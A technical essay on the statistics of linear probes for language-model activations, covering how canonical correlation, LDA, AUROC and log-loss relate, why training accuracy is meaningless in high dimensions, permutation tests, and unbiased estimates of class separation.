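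Exclusive-or also shows how a second classifier can recover a property that a linear probe cannot. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) consider four clusters, one in each quadrant, with the same label in opposite quadrants. A four-class softmax classifier, which is linear until it picks the largest output, can identify the quadrant and therefore the label.

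### A floor under accuracy

The examples show that a given ρ puts no useful upper limit on accuracy. A lower limit follows from Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's. For any variable with variance σ², the probability of falling at least t below the mean is at most σ²/(σ² + t²).

Take balanced classes whose LDA scores have the same variance, standardised to 1, and put the threshold at the midpoint again. A positive sentence gets the wrong label only if its score is at least Δ/2 below its class average, and the inequality limits the probability of this to

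1/(1 + Δ²/4) = 4/(4 + Δ²) = 1 − ρ².

The same limit applies to negative sentences. Hence

accuracy ≥ ρ².

The bound still holds if the two classes have different variances. For fixed t, σ²/(σ² + t²) is concave in σ², so the average of the two classes' limits is at most the limit at their average variance.

This guarantee is weak. At ρ = 0.9 it ensures only 81% accuracy, compared with 98% for normal classes, and at ρ = 0.71 it ensures only 50%, which is chance. At lower values of ρ, some threshold on the LDA score still beats 50% as long as ρ is above zero. This is because the gap between the two means equals the signed area between the classes' cumulative distributions, so if no threshold favoured the positive class, that class could not have the higher mean.

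### What equal class means guarantee

A correlation of zero limits how low a linear probe's expected loss can be, although it did not prevent 95% accuracy in the rare-value example. The correlation is zero exactly when the two classes have the same mean activation. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that the class means are equal if and only if, for every loss that is convex in the score, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant answer. Such losses include the log-loss of logistic regression, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines.

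One direction follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the loss is convex, a linear probe's expected loss within each class is at least its loss at the class's average score. If the class means coincide, both classes have the same average score, so a constant probe that gives every sentence this score does at least as well as the original probe.

For the other direction, start a logistic probe at the best constant answer, with all weights at zero and a predicted probability of π for every sentence. The derivative of the expected log-loss with respect to the weights is then

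πE[x] − E[xy] = −Cov(x, y) = −π(1−π)d.

Unless d is zero, a small step along d lowers the loss. So ρ = 0 means exactly that a linear probe trained on log-loss with unlimited data learns to ignore the activations.

The theorem doesn't apply to accuracy because the loss behind accuracy, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is not convex. A wrong answer counts the same however far its score is from the threshold. In the rare-value example, the score −(x + ½) classifies 95% of sentences correctly, but the positive sentences with an activation of 9 get a score of −9.5 and a log-loss of almost 14 bits each. They raise the average log-loss to about 1.3 bits, worse than the 1 bit for answering "fifty-fifty" every time, and rescaling the score can't bring it below 1 bit. Logistic regression would therefore set the weights to zero and get 50% accuracy, although a linear rule with 95% accuracy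 exists.

Belrose and colleagues list "statistical parity" for every linear classifier as one of their equivalent conditions, and they define it by average scores rather than decisions. In the rare-value example, the two classes have equal average scores, yet the threshold at −½ labels 90% of one class positive and none of the other.

The theorem also applies only to the population in which the means are equal, and the means can still differ within subgroups. He and colleagues examined embeddings of chest radiographs in which chest tubes were strongly associated with the diagnosis. After equalising the average embeddings of patients with and without a tube, they could still detect the tube among patients who shared a diagnosis. They also warn that a logistic probe fitted to the same data as the eraser has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that score is no evidence about new data.

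### Unequal covariances

Canonical correlation does not determine accuracy when the classes are normally distributed but have different covariances. Suppose the activation has mean 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 for negative sentences and 3 for positive ones. Because the means are equal, ρ is 0. Still, values far from zero come mostly from positive sentences, so a single threshold at 1.57 is right 62% of the time. A quadratic rule that labels a sentence positive when its activation is above 1.57 or below −1.57 is right 74% of the time. If the covariances were equal, the best linear probe would be as accurate as the best probe of any kind.

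The effect can be small if the means differ substantially. *Unequal Covariance Awareness for Fisher Discriminant Analysis and Its Variants in Classification* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the projected class means are 0 and 3 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The midpoint rule assigns a value of 1.4 to the class centred on 0. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it belongs to the other class, because it lies 1.4 standard deviations from the mean of 0 and only 0.8 from the mean of 3. They propose always measuring distance in each class's own standard deviations, and report better results on several datasets.

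If the classes in their example are normal and equally common, the midpoint rule assigns 1.4 to the more probable class, since the density there is 0.150 for the narrow class and 0.145 for the wide one. Dividing by the standard deviation ignores that a wider distribution also has a lower peak. Moving the threshold from the midpoint, 1.5, to the best cut, 1.42, improves on the midpoint's 85.3% accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The formula Φ(Δ/2) with the pooled variance gives 82.9%, which is about two and a half points too low.

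With several activations, the direction most correlated with the property can differ from the one that classifies it most accurately. The most correlated direction is the LDA direction, which maximises the gap between the class means relative to the average of the two class variances, whereas a threshold's accuracy depends on each variance separately.

### Logistic regression and LDA

Lee and Wang describe LDA as a model of the activations and labels together, and logistic regression as a model of the label given the activations, without assuming a distribution for the activations. As the sample grows, the two methods converge to the same probe if the classes are normal with a shared covariance, but otherwise they can converge to very different probes.

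In an extreme case, the activation is 0 for negative sentences and, for positive ones, either 1 (probability 0.9) or 101 (probability 0.1). The positive mean is 11, so LDA with balanced classes puts its threshold at 5.5, misses 90% of the positive sentences and is 55% accurate. Logistic regression puts the threshold between 0 and 1 and classifies every sentence correctly. Its weights would grow without limit on separable data like these, so in practice the researcher penalises them or stops the fitting early. The same activation therefore has a canonical correlation of 0.25 and a logistic probe accuracy of 100%.

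When the assumptions of LDA do hold, it makes better use of the examples than logistic regression. Efron (1975) found logistic regression typically between one half and two thirds as effective, meaning that for the same large sample, its error exceeds the oracle error by 1.5 to 2 times as much as LDA's does. Lee and Wang extended the comparison to the linear support vector machine, another common choice for probes, and found it two fifths to two thirds as effective as LDA when the oracle error is between 4% and 10%.

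These ratios make little difference to accuracy when there are few activations and many examples. With 20 activations, 2,000 balanced examples and Δ = 3, the large-sample formula in Lee and Wang's paper puts LDA about 0.14 percentage points below the ceiling of 93.3%. A logistic probe with an efficiency of one half to two thirds would be 0.21 to 0.28 points below it. A researcher who doubts that the activations are normally distributed can therefore use logistic regression and lose little accuracy, but this calculation does not apply to a probe with thousands of activations.

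### Choosing a scale

When the classes are normal with a shared covariance and the dataset is fixed, every scale discussed so far gives the same ranking of layers, because each depends only on Δ. The choice of scale matters when base rates differ, probes are close to perfect, or scores are far from normal.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to explain but the hardest to compare across datasets, because it changes with the base rate and the threshold. Its one advantage over ρ and Δ is that a few extreme activations on the correct side cannot lower it.

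AUROC needs no threshold, and He and colleagues recommend it for comparing attributes with different base rates, because a score unrelated to the label has an expected AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate. But AUROC approaches its maximum faster than accuracy does, so it can make a probe look better than it is. The probes for planted arithmetic errors exceeded an AUROC of 0.98, which corresponds to Δ = 2.9 and a balanced accuracy of 93% under the normal formulas. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 95%.

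The separation Δ is the most natural unit for comparing strongly encoded properties because it has no upper limit and does not depend on the base rate. But it uses only means and variances, so it fails in all three examples above. The canonical correlation ρ fails in the same examples and also changes with the base rate. Its advantages are that ρ² is the share of the label's variance that a linear probe can explain, and that it gives the lower bound on accuracy.

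Log-loss measures the quality of the probe's probabilities. Subtracting it from the log-loss of the best constant answer gives a measure of encoding. When the probe is the best of its kind, Ravfogel and colleagues call this difference 𝒱-information, after earlier work by Xu and colleagues. For normal classes with Δ = 2 and balanced labels, the constant answer has a log-loss of 1 bit per sentence and the best probe 0.51 bits, a difference of 0.49 bits. At π = 0.05, the constant answer has a log-loss of 0.29 bits and the best probe 0.17, a difference of only 0.12 bits. Log-loss therefore depends on the base rate too. It also depends on the size of the weights, since dividing all the weights and the constant term by a thousand leaves every classification unchanged but moves the log-loss close to 1 bit.

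For comparisons across properties, I would report AUROC and the base rate, and add Δ where AUROC is too close to 1 to separate the candidates. A researcher can also check whether the conversions are reasonable for a given probe. If the scores in each class are normal with equal variance, the separation along the probe's direction is s = √2Φ⁻¹(AUROC), even when that direction is not optimal, and the balanced accuracy at the midpoint between the class averages is Φ(s/2). If the balanced accuracy measured on a large held-out set clearly differs from this value, the normal formulas do not describe the scores.

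## Why accuracy on the training examples fails in high dimensions

When a probe's class means and covariance are estimated from n labelled examples, its accuracy on those same examples can be high even if the labels are unrelated to the activations. With enough activation dimensions, a probe fitted to random labels is as accurate on its training data as a probe fitted to a real property.

### The correlation that noise produces

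Suppose someone labels the review sentences "positive" and "negative" at random. The population correlation ρ is then zero, but the sample canonical correlation ρ̂, computed on the n training examples, is above zero because fitting the weights picks up chance correlations between the representation and the labels.

Geometry determines how far ρ̂² is above zero. Subtracting the average from the n labels gives a vector whose entries sum to zero, so it lies in a space of n−1 dimensions. Each of the p activations, centred in the same way across the n examples, gives another vector in this space, and together these vectors span a p-dimensional subspace. Least squares projects the label vector onto this subspace, and ρ̂² is the squared length of the projection divided by the squared length of the label vector.

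If the activations are normally distributed and independent of the labels, the subspace has a uniformly random orientation relative to the label vector. With axes chosen so that the first p span the subspace,

ρ̂² = (z₁² + … + z_p²) / (z₁² + … + z_{n−1}²),

where the z's are independent standard normal variables. This ratio follows a Beta(p/2, (n−p−1)/2) distribution. Each of the n−1 squares has the same expected share of the total, so the mean of ρ̂² is p/(n−1). Correlations among the activations make no difference, because an invertible linear map leaves the subspace unchanged, and neither does the base rate.

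With p = 100 dimensions and n = 201 examples, the squared training correlation for random labels has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A real property with Δ = 2 and balanced classes has a population squared correlation of ρ² = 0.5, so random labels typically match it on the training examples. At a base rate of 0.1, the real property's ρ² falls to 0.26, while random labels still average 0.5.

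Training accuracy is just as misleading. The least-squares scores of the training sentences are roughly normal within each class, so with balanced labels the training accuracy is about Φ(ρ̂/√(1−ρ̂²)). This gives 84% for the random labels, the same as the oracle accuracy for Δ = 2.

Coincidences raise the scores of real properties too. With the same p and n, the property with Δ = 2 has a ρ̂² of about 0.75 on the training data and a training accuracy of about 96%. Statisticians correct the squared correlation with the adjusted R²,

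1 − (1 − ρ̂²)(n−1)/(n−p−1),

which turns 0.75 back into 0.5, and turns the 0.5 from random labels into 0. The correction removes the average inflation but magnifies the random variation. With 100 activations and only 111 examples, it multiplies 1 − ρ̂² by 11, and the adjusted value for random labels has a standard deviation of about 0.4.

### Random labels that a probe gets entirely right

Training accuracy can reach 100% even when ρ̂ is well below 1, because the scores only have to fall on the correct sides of the threshold. This happens in some of the earlier non-normal examples.

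In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling n points a linear classifier can reproduce. Let C(n, d) be the number of such labellings when the classifier has d adjustable numbers, which for a probe means p weights and a constant, so d = p + 1. Now add one more point. Every labelling that was separable before stays separable with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work exactly when a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one adjustable number, so there are C(n, d−1) labellings of this kind, and

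C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1).

Starting from a single point, which has two possible labellings, this recursion gives

C(n, p+1) = 2 Σₖ₌₀ᵖ (n−1 choose k).

Dividing this count by the 2ⁿ possible labellings gives the probability of getting at most p heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. For two activations and four points, the probability of at most two heads in three tosses is 7/8, so a straight line can reproduce 14 of the 16 labellings. When the four points form a square, the two exceptions are the exclusive-or pattern and its reverse.

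The count does not require normal distributions. It requires only that the points be in general position, meaning, roughly, that no more of them than necessary lie on a common line, plane or hyperplane. For large n, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of notes on the result, gives a normal approximation. For a probe with a constant term, it becomes

probability of separable labels ≈ Φ((2(p+1) − n)/√n).

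The probability is one half at n = 2(p+1) and falls quickly from nearly one to almost zero as n increases past that point. With p = 100 and n = 180, it is 0.95. The following values are for 100 activations and random labels.

| Training examples | Mean ρ̂² | Training accuracy of least squares | Probability that some linear probe makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 150 | 0.67 | 92% | over 99.9% |
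| 180 | 0.56 | 87% | 95% |
| 202 | 0.50 | 84% | 50% |
| 250 | 0.40 | 79% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 63% | practically 0 |

The choice of probe affects training accuracy when there are between 101 and about 200 examples. Unpenalised logistic regression finds a separating boundary whenever one exists, because separating the classes lets the training loss approach zero. Least squares also penalises spread in the scores within each class, so it misclassifies some examples that another boundary would get right. On the same 180 randomly labelled examples, logistic regression could therefore reach a training accuracy of 100% and least squares only 87%.

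A probe can fit random labels even on a large dataset. With 2,048 activations and 4,000 sentences, as in the earlier example, random labels give an average ρ̂² of 0.51 and have a 94% probability of being linearly separable.

### Data piling

When p reaches n−1, every labelling gives a perfect fit. A perfect least-squares fit must satisfy

wᵀxᵢ + b = yᵢ

for every training example, which is n equations in p + 1 unknowns. If the examples are in general position and p ≥ n−1, these equations always have a solution. The sample canonical correlation is then exactly 1 for any labels, random or real. Statisticians call this a unit canonical correlation, a term that appears in the title of *Unit canonical correlations and high-dimensional discriminant analysis* (2011).

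Lee (2015), in *High Dimension Low Sample Size Asymptotic Analysis of Canonical Correlation Analysis*, simulated two sets of variables with a true canonical correlation of 0.7. Each set had 200 or 500 variables, measured on 20 or 80 examples. When no direction had a much larger variance than the rest, the sample correlation was always perfect, but the estimated weights were nearly perpendicular to the true ones, so the perfect correlation did not show that the method had found the relationship.

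The solution to the equations also scores every positive training sentence exactly 1 and every negative one exactly 0. Ahn and Marron (2010) study directions with this property, known as data piling, in *The maximal data piling direction for discrimination*. Infinitely many directions pile the data completely, and the maximal data piling direction puts the two piles furthest apart.

Ahn (2006), in *High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data Analysis*, fitted a linear classifier to the activity of 5,705 genes in 105 breast cancer patients, of whom 71 had survived and 34 had died. The classifier separated the training data perfectly, projecting all the survivors to one point and all the patients who had died to another. In ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly tests the classifier on patients left out of the fit, its error rate was 50%. Predicting survival for everyone, without using the gene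 data, would have been wrong for only 32% of the patients.

Piling is not always this harmful. In another of Ahn's examples, with 50 variables and 40 training examples, the true class means were 10.4 standard deviations apart. The piling direction was about 60 degrees from the best direction, which halved the separation to 5.2 standard deviations, but that is still enough for over 99% accuracy on new data. *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022) studies this kind of "benign overfitting", in which a classifier fits its training data perfectly and still performs well on new data. Training accuracy is 100% whether the overfitting is benign or harmful.

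### Where Fisher's criterion and canonical correlation part

The proof that canonical correlation and LDA give the same direction requires inverting the within-class covariance. Estimating this matrix from n examples involves subtracting two class means, so the estimate Σ̂_w has rank at most n−2 and has no inverse when p ≥ n−1. Estimating the total covariance Σ̂ involves subtracting only one mean, so its rank can reach n−1.

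Along any direction that piles the data, the within-class variance W is zero and the between-class variance B is positive, so Fisher's ratio B/W is infinite and the squared correlation B/(B + W) is 1. In high dimensions, infinitely many directions maximize both criteria, so the computed direction depends on how the researcher or the software chooses among them.

Chang et al. describe maximal data piling as a natural extension of Fisher's discriminant. Among directions with no within-class scatter, it chooses the one with the largest gap between the class means. Another common choice is to replace the inverse in the formula Σ̂_w⁻¹d̂, where d̂ is the estimated mean difference, with the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse inverts Σ̂_w along the directions with within-class variance and gives zero along all others.

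These two choices lead to very different probes. To see why, split the estimated mean difference into two perpendicular parts,

d̂ = d_in + d_out,

where d_in lies in the space spanned by the training examples' deviations from their own class means, and d_out is perpendicular to that space. The pseudo-inverse of Σ̂_w removes d_out and uses only d_in. But applying the pseudo-inverse of the total covariance Σ̂ to d̂ gives a multiple of d_out, which Ahn shows to be the maximal data piling direction. The two probe directions are therefore perpendicular if both parts of d̂ are nonzero.

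Suppose, for example, that two positive sentences have activations (2, 1) and (4, 1), and one negative sentence has activations (0, 0). The class means differ by (3, 1), and activations within a class vary only along the first coordinate, so d_in = (3, 0) and d_out = (0, 1).

| Formula | Direction | Scores of the three sentences | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-inverse of total covariance | (0, 1) | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
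| Pseudo-inverse of within-class covariance | (1, 0) | 2, 4, 0 | 0.87 |

The total-covariance formula gives no weight to the activation with the larger class difference because that activation varies within the positive class. The within-class formula gives no weight to the activation that doesn't vary within either class in this tiny sample. Neither formula is right in general, because a direction with no within-class variance among the training examples will usually have some in the population.

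For p < n−1, the formulas again agree whenever the estimated within-class covariance is invertible. In Ahn's simulations with 50 training examples, the two methods had identical error rates on new data up to 48 variables and different rates beyond that.

Researchers can also replace the covariance estimate. *Asymptotic Theory for Discriminant Analysis in High Dimension Low Sample Size* (Tamatani, 2015) lists several ways to handle a singular covariance matrix. *Multi-Class Discriminant Function Based on Canonical Correlation* (Tamatani, Naito and Koch, 2013) keeps only the diagonal, so each activation's weight depends on its own variance and class means. This gives a unique direction for two classes, but the probe can no longer use one neuron to cancel noise in another. Researchers probing language models more often use a ridge penalty, which also makes the matrix invertible.

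### Forty-eight prompts in 4,096 dimensions

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) shows how these problems affect probes of language models. The paper examines how models handle subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Its main probing dataset has 24 prompts on sensitive topics, such as Tiananmen and Tibet, and 24 matched prompts on other subjects. At each layer examined, Frank fitted a ridge classifier with a penalty of 1 to the activations at the last token. In Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 4,096 activations per layer, γ is about 85.

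The classifier reached 100% training accuracy at every layer examined in all nine models. Frank then fitted the same classifier to three pairs of unrelated topics (food and technology, science and history, and geography and music), with eight prompts per topic. These "null probes" also scored 100% at all twelve layers examined in Qwen3-8B and all sixteen in Microsoft's Phi-4. A perfect score on the political prompts therefore did not show that the models treat politics specially.

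A language model may well encode the difference between food and technology, so the null probes don't show that the score comes from the number of dimensions. To address this, Frank ran a second control, shuffling the 48 labels 200 times and refitting the classifier each time. From layer 3 of Qwen3-8B onwards, training accuracy was still 100%. The counting argument predicts this, since 48 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions are separable under every possible labelling. The earliest layers may be an exception because many prompts end in the same token, so their activations there are nearly identical.

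Frank concluded that training accuracy is "formally non-diagnostic in this regime" and ranked it lowest of four levels of evidence, below held-out generalisation and causal intervention. In six-fold cross-validation, accuracy was about 50% with shuffled labels, but between 73% and 100% across eight models with the true labels. The prompts therefore contained a signal that generalised to held-out examples, but it could not be detected from training accuracy.

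### What shuffling the labels can rule out

Frank's shuffling is a permutation test. The researcher first chooses a score, such as cross-validated accuracy, and computes it with the true labels. Next, the researcher randomly reassigns the same labels among the examples, refits the probe, recomputes the score and repeats this B times. If m of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the true one, the p-value is

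(m + 1)/(B + 1).

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

Shuffling the labels breaks only their link to the activations and leaves the activations, sample size and base rate unchanged, so it doesn't require the normal distribution behind the Beta formula. The average ρ̂² over all shuffles is exactly p/(n−1) for any activations with an invertible sample covariance. A low p-value is evidence against the explanation that the probe scored well only because it was flexible, the sample was small or one label was common.

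This holds only if the researcher repeats every step that used the labels for each shuffle. If the reported score was the best of twelve layers, the researcher must also test all twelve layers on each shuffle and keep the best score. Otherwise the test compares the maximum of twelve scores with single scores, and noise can look significant.

Shuffling labels one at a time also assumes that the examples are interchangeable when there is no real effect. Suppose the dataset has ten sentences from each of 100 reviews, and all sentences from a review share its label. Sentences by the same writer resemble one another, so a probe can score well on held-out sentences by detecting which review they came from. Shuffling individual labels removes this advantage from the shuffled runs, so the true score looks too impressive by comparison. The researcher should instead shuffle the labels of whole reviews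 and put all sentences from a review in either the training data or the test data. For matched pairs of prompts, the equivalent is to swap labels at random within each pair.

The p-value also depends on the choice of score. If the true labels and every shuffled set of labels give a training accuracy of 100%, then m = B and the p-value is 1. This is not evidence that the model lacks the property, because no property could have scored higher. Cross-validated accuracy can differ between the true and the shuffled labels, as the results for the political prompts show.

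Even a tiny p-value from a valid permutation test doesn't show which property the probe uses. If the positive reviews are also longer, shuffling the labels breaks their link with length as well as with sentiment, so a probe that detects only length will pass the test.

A small p-value does not imply strong encoding either. With 100 activations and 10,001 balanced examples, shuffled labels give an average ρ̂² of 0.01 with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. A real property with ρ = 0.1 gives about 0.02, roughly seven standard deviations above the shuffled average, so the test would almost certainly detect it. But under the normal model, the best possible probe for that property is only 54% accurate.

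## How held-out accuracy depends on the number of labelled examples

Testing a probe on new examples removes the inflation that makes training accuracy useless in high dimensions, but held-out accuracy is still, on average, lower than the oracle accuracy. This is because a probe fitted to n examples relies on imperfect estimates of the class means and the covariance. The gap grows with the dimension-to-sample ratio γ = p/n, and for LDA without a ridge penalty, a short formula gives its size.

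### What the estimated means and covariance cost

Wang and Jiang assume normal classes with a shared covariance, and let p and n grow together while γ stays fixed below 1. With balanced classes, the held-out accuracy of LDA then approaches

accuracy = Φ(Δ²√(1−γ) / (2√(Δ²+4γ))).

At γ = 0, this equals the oracle accuracy, Φ(Δ/2). Only training examples count towards n, so a researcher who sets aside a fifth of 5,000 sentences for testing has n = 4,000.

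The 4γ comes from error in the estimated means. Changing coordinates so that the within-class covariance is the identity matrix affects neither Δ nor LDA's predictions, and the true mean difference d then has length Δ. Each class mean averages n/2 examples, so each coordinate of the estimated difference has an error variance of 2/n + 2/n = 4/n. Over p coordinates, the squared length of the error is about 4p/n = 4γ. In high dimensions this error is nearly perpendicular to d, so the estimated difference has a squared length of about Δ² + 4γ. Only the part along d separates new examples, so the gap between the classes, measured along the estimated difference, shrinks from Δ to Δ²/√(Δ²+4γ).

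The factor √(1−γ) comes from estimating the covariance. If the researcher knows the class means but has to estimate the covariance, the probe's weights in the same coordinates are Σ̂_w⁻¹d instead of d. In *Asymptotic Generalization Bound of Fisher’s Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Bian and Tao (2015) use random matrix theory to show that, in the limit, this multiplies the gap between the classes' mean scores by 1/(1−γ) and the variance of the scores within a class by 1/(1−γ)³. The gap divided by the standard deviation is therefore √(1−γ) times the true separation.

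For Δ = 2, where the oracle accuracy is 84%, the two costs combine as follows.

| γ | Only the means estimated | Only the covariance estimated | Both estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 62% | 59% |

As γ approaches 1, accuracy falls to 50% however large Δ is. When γ is small, the shortfall is roughly

φ(Δ/2) · (Δ/4 + 1/Δ) · γ,

where φ is the standard normal density. The Δ/4 comes from the covariance and the 1/Δ from the means. The two are equal at Δ = 2, while errors in the means matter more for weakly encoded properties and errors in the covariance for strongly encoded ones. This approximation also reproduces LDA's small loss of accuracy in the earlier comparison with logistic regression.

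Bian and Tao had already used the same two factors to derive a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They treat each error as an angle between the estimated and the true direction and assume the worst case, in which the angles add. At Δ = 2 and γ = 0.5, the angles are 35° and 45°, and the guaranteed accuracy is 57%. Wang and Jiang's limit is 72% because the two errors point in unrelated directions, so the cosines of the angles multiply.

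Both results depend on p/n, so the number of examples only has to grow in proportion to the number of activations, even though the covariance matrix has about p²/2 distinct entries. In the earlier example with 2,048 activations and 4,000 sentences, LDA would classify between 71% and 72% of new sentences correctly if Δ = 2.

### The same property in a narrow and a wide layer

Language models differ a lot in width. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives 512 activations per layer for Pythia-70m, 1,024 for Pythia-410m and 5,120 for Qwen-14B. Suppose two layers encode a property equally strongly, with Δ = 2, but one has 512 activations and the other 4,096. A researcher who trains LDA on both would get these held-out accuracies:

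| Training examples | 512 activations | 4,096 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82% | 62% |
| 10,000 | 83% | 74% |
| 40,000 | 84% | 82% |
| 200,000 | 84% | 84% |

With 5,000 examples, the narrow layer seems to encode the property far better, although the best possible linear probe is equally accurate on both layers. To score 82% with the same 5,000 examples, the wide layer would need a separation of about 4.6, which corresponds to an oracle accuracy of 99%. A layer in which the property is almost perfectly separable can therefore get the same score as one in which the best possible linear probe is wrong 16% of the time. Training the wide layer's probe on eight times as many examples makes γ the same for both layers and removes the difference in accuracy.

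This problem affects comparisons between models, but usually not comparisons between layers of one model, because those layers have the same width. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) probed 25 models on 67 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The share of datasets on which the probe succeeded ranged from 13.4% for Pythia-14m to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B, and the number of parameters was its best predictor. Larger models also tend to be wider, and for unpenalised LDA with a fixed number of examples, extra width lowers the score. Width could therefore hide part of an upward trend with model size but could not produce one.

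*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fits learning curves for probes on models of different sizes. In its fitted law, quadrupling a model's parameters halves the number of labels needed to cover the same share of the distance to the ceiling. With Δ fixed and no penalty, the LDA formula predicts that probes on wider models need more labels, so at least one of those assumptions must fail for these probes. Larger models may separate the classes better, or the probes may benefit from a penalty that favours high-variance directions.

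Width also matters when a researcher uses a more flexible probe. A quadratic probe adds the squares and products of the activations as features, so 512 activations become more than 131,000 features, and the 5,120 activations of Qwen-14B become over 13 million. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the full quadratic probe for whether a word is singular or plural took 44 minutes to train with 512 activations as input. The linear probe took 38 seconds, and its balanced accuracy was at least as high.

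### Estimating Δ² without the bias

A researcher could try to avoid the problem by estimating Δ² directly from all the examples. The obvious estimate inserts the sample means and covariance into the definition:

D² = d̂ᵀΣ̂_w⁻¹d̂.

This is too high on average, for the same two reasons that make held-out accuracy too low. Squaring the estimated mean difference adds its error variance, which for classes of n₁ and n₂ examples contributes p(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) = pn/(n₁n₂). Inverting the estimated covariance then multiplies the total by (n−2)/(n−p−3) on average. For normal data the sample means and covariance are independent, so the expected value of D² is

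[(n−2)/(n−p−3)] · [Δ² + pn/(n₁n₂)].

Solving for Δ² gives an unbiased estimate,

Δ̂² = [(n−p−3)/(n−2)] · D² − pn/(n₁n₂).

The first factor follows from an exact result that Bodnar, Mazur and colleagues (2017) use to analyse LDA in *Discriminant analysis in small and large dimensions*. The quantity (n−2)d̂ᵀΣ_w⁻¹d̂/D², where d̂ᵀΣ_w⁻¹d̂ is the squared distance under the true covariance, has a chi-square distribution with n−p−1 degrees of freedom, however the examples are divided between the classes. The reciprocal of such a variable has a mean of 1/(n−p−3).

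With 100 activations, 200 examples of each class and Δ = 2, the true squared distance Δ² is 4. Error in the estimated means adds 100 × 400/(200 × 200) = 1, and error in the estimated covariance multiplies the sum by 398/297, so D² averages 6.7. A D² of 6.7 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, but the oracle accuracy is 84%, and a probe trained on all 400 examples classifies about 78% of new ones correctly. The correction divides 6.7 by 398/297 to get 5, then subtracts 1 to get 4. The following table adds the two layers from the width comparison.

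| | p = 100, n = 400 | p = 512, n = 5,000 | p = 4,096, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average D² | 6.7 | 4.9 | 40 |
| Accuracy that D² suggests | 90% | 87% | 99.9% |
| Oracle accuracy | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Held-out accuracy of LDA | 78% | 82% | 62% |
| Standard deviation of Δ̂² | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

In the wide layer, the accuracy implied by the uncorrected estimate differs from the held-out probe's accuracy by almost 40 percentage points. The corrected estimate is usually between 3.6 and 4.4, corresponding to an oracle accuracy of 83% to 85%. If the normal model holds, 5,000 examples are therefore enough to estimate how good the best probe would be, even though they are too few to train a good probe.

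### The same correction in neuroscience

Neuroscientists ask a similar question about recordings from the brain. They show an animal two slightly different stimuli, such as striped patterns at two orientations, and measure how well a linear decoder could tell them apart from the responses of N neurons. Their measure is linear Fisher information,

I = f′ᵀΣ⁻¹f′,

where f′ is the change in the average responses per degree of rotation and Σ is the covariance of the responses to a fixed stimulus. As *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* notes, the means and covariances determine it completely, and the same is true of Δ. If the stimuli differ by dθ degrees, the mean difference is f′dθ, so I·dθ² = Δ².

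Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations*, derived an unbiased estimate of I for T trials of each stimulus. It multiplies the plug-in estimate by (2T−N−3)/(2T−2) and subtracts 2N/(T·dθ²). Setting n = 2T and p = N and multiplying by dθ² gives the formula for Δ̂² with n₁ = n₂. The paper's *Correction* (2016) restores a missing factor of one half in the definition of dθ. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* applied the estimate to macaque recordings after discarding trials at random until every stimulus had the same number. The version with separate n₁ and n₂ makes that unnecessary.

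Kanitscheider and colleagues also tested the correction. With 50 simulated neurons and 250 trials per stimulus, their direct estimate came within 11% of the true information, and a cross-validated decoder came within 24%. The decoder needed 1,000 trials to match the direct estimate with 250. With fewer trials per stimulus than neurons, however, the decoder could be more accurate.

They then used recordings of 52 units in a macaque's visual cortex, with 900 trials per stimulus. The true information was unknown, but the corrected estimate came within 10% of its final value after 50 to 150 trials, depending on the stimuli. This result is encouraging because spike counts are not normally distributed. The decoder's training and validation results still differed after all 900 trials. The corrected estimate became biased in small samples when the team counted spikes over only 50 milliseconds, a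 window in which 19% of trials contained no spikes. Activations that are zero for most inputs might cause a similar bias in a neural network.

The variance of the estimate grows without bound as n falls towards p + 5, and the formula is useless for smaller n. In the wide layer, the correction multiplies D² by 0.18 before subtracting 3.3, so even a modest error in that multiplier would shift the answer noticeably. Such an error could arise if many of the 5,000 sentences are near-duplicates.

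### Cross-validated Mahalanobis distance

A different approach removes the error in the means without a formula for its size. Split the examples into two independent parts, A and B, estimate the mean difference in each, and compute

d̂_AᵀΣ̂_w⁻¹d̂_B.

The errors in d̂_A and d̂_B are independent, so their product averages to zero, whereas the square of a single error is always positive. Researchers usually repeat the calculation over several splits and average the results. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016) proves that this estimate is unbiased and derives its variance, which increases with the true distance. If the classes don't differ, the estimate is negative about half the time. Researchers should keep these negative values, because replacing them with zero would bring the bias back.

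The proof assumes the covariance is known, and *Representational models* states that the estimate is unbiased only if the error covariance is correct. In the example with 100 activations and 400 examples, cross-validation removes the added 1 but not the factor from the inverted covariance, so the estimate would average about 5.4 when the true value is 4. Multiplying by a factor like (n−p−3)/(n−2) corrects this bias for normally distributed data. Brain imaging often has more measurement channels than time points, and Diedrichsen and colleagues shrink the covariance towards its diagonal, which changes the quantity they measure.

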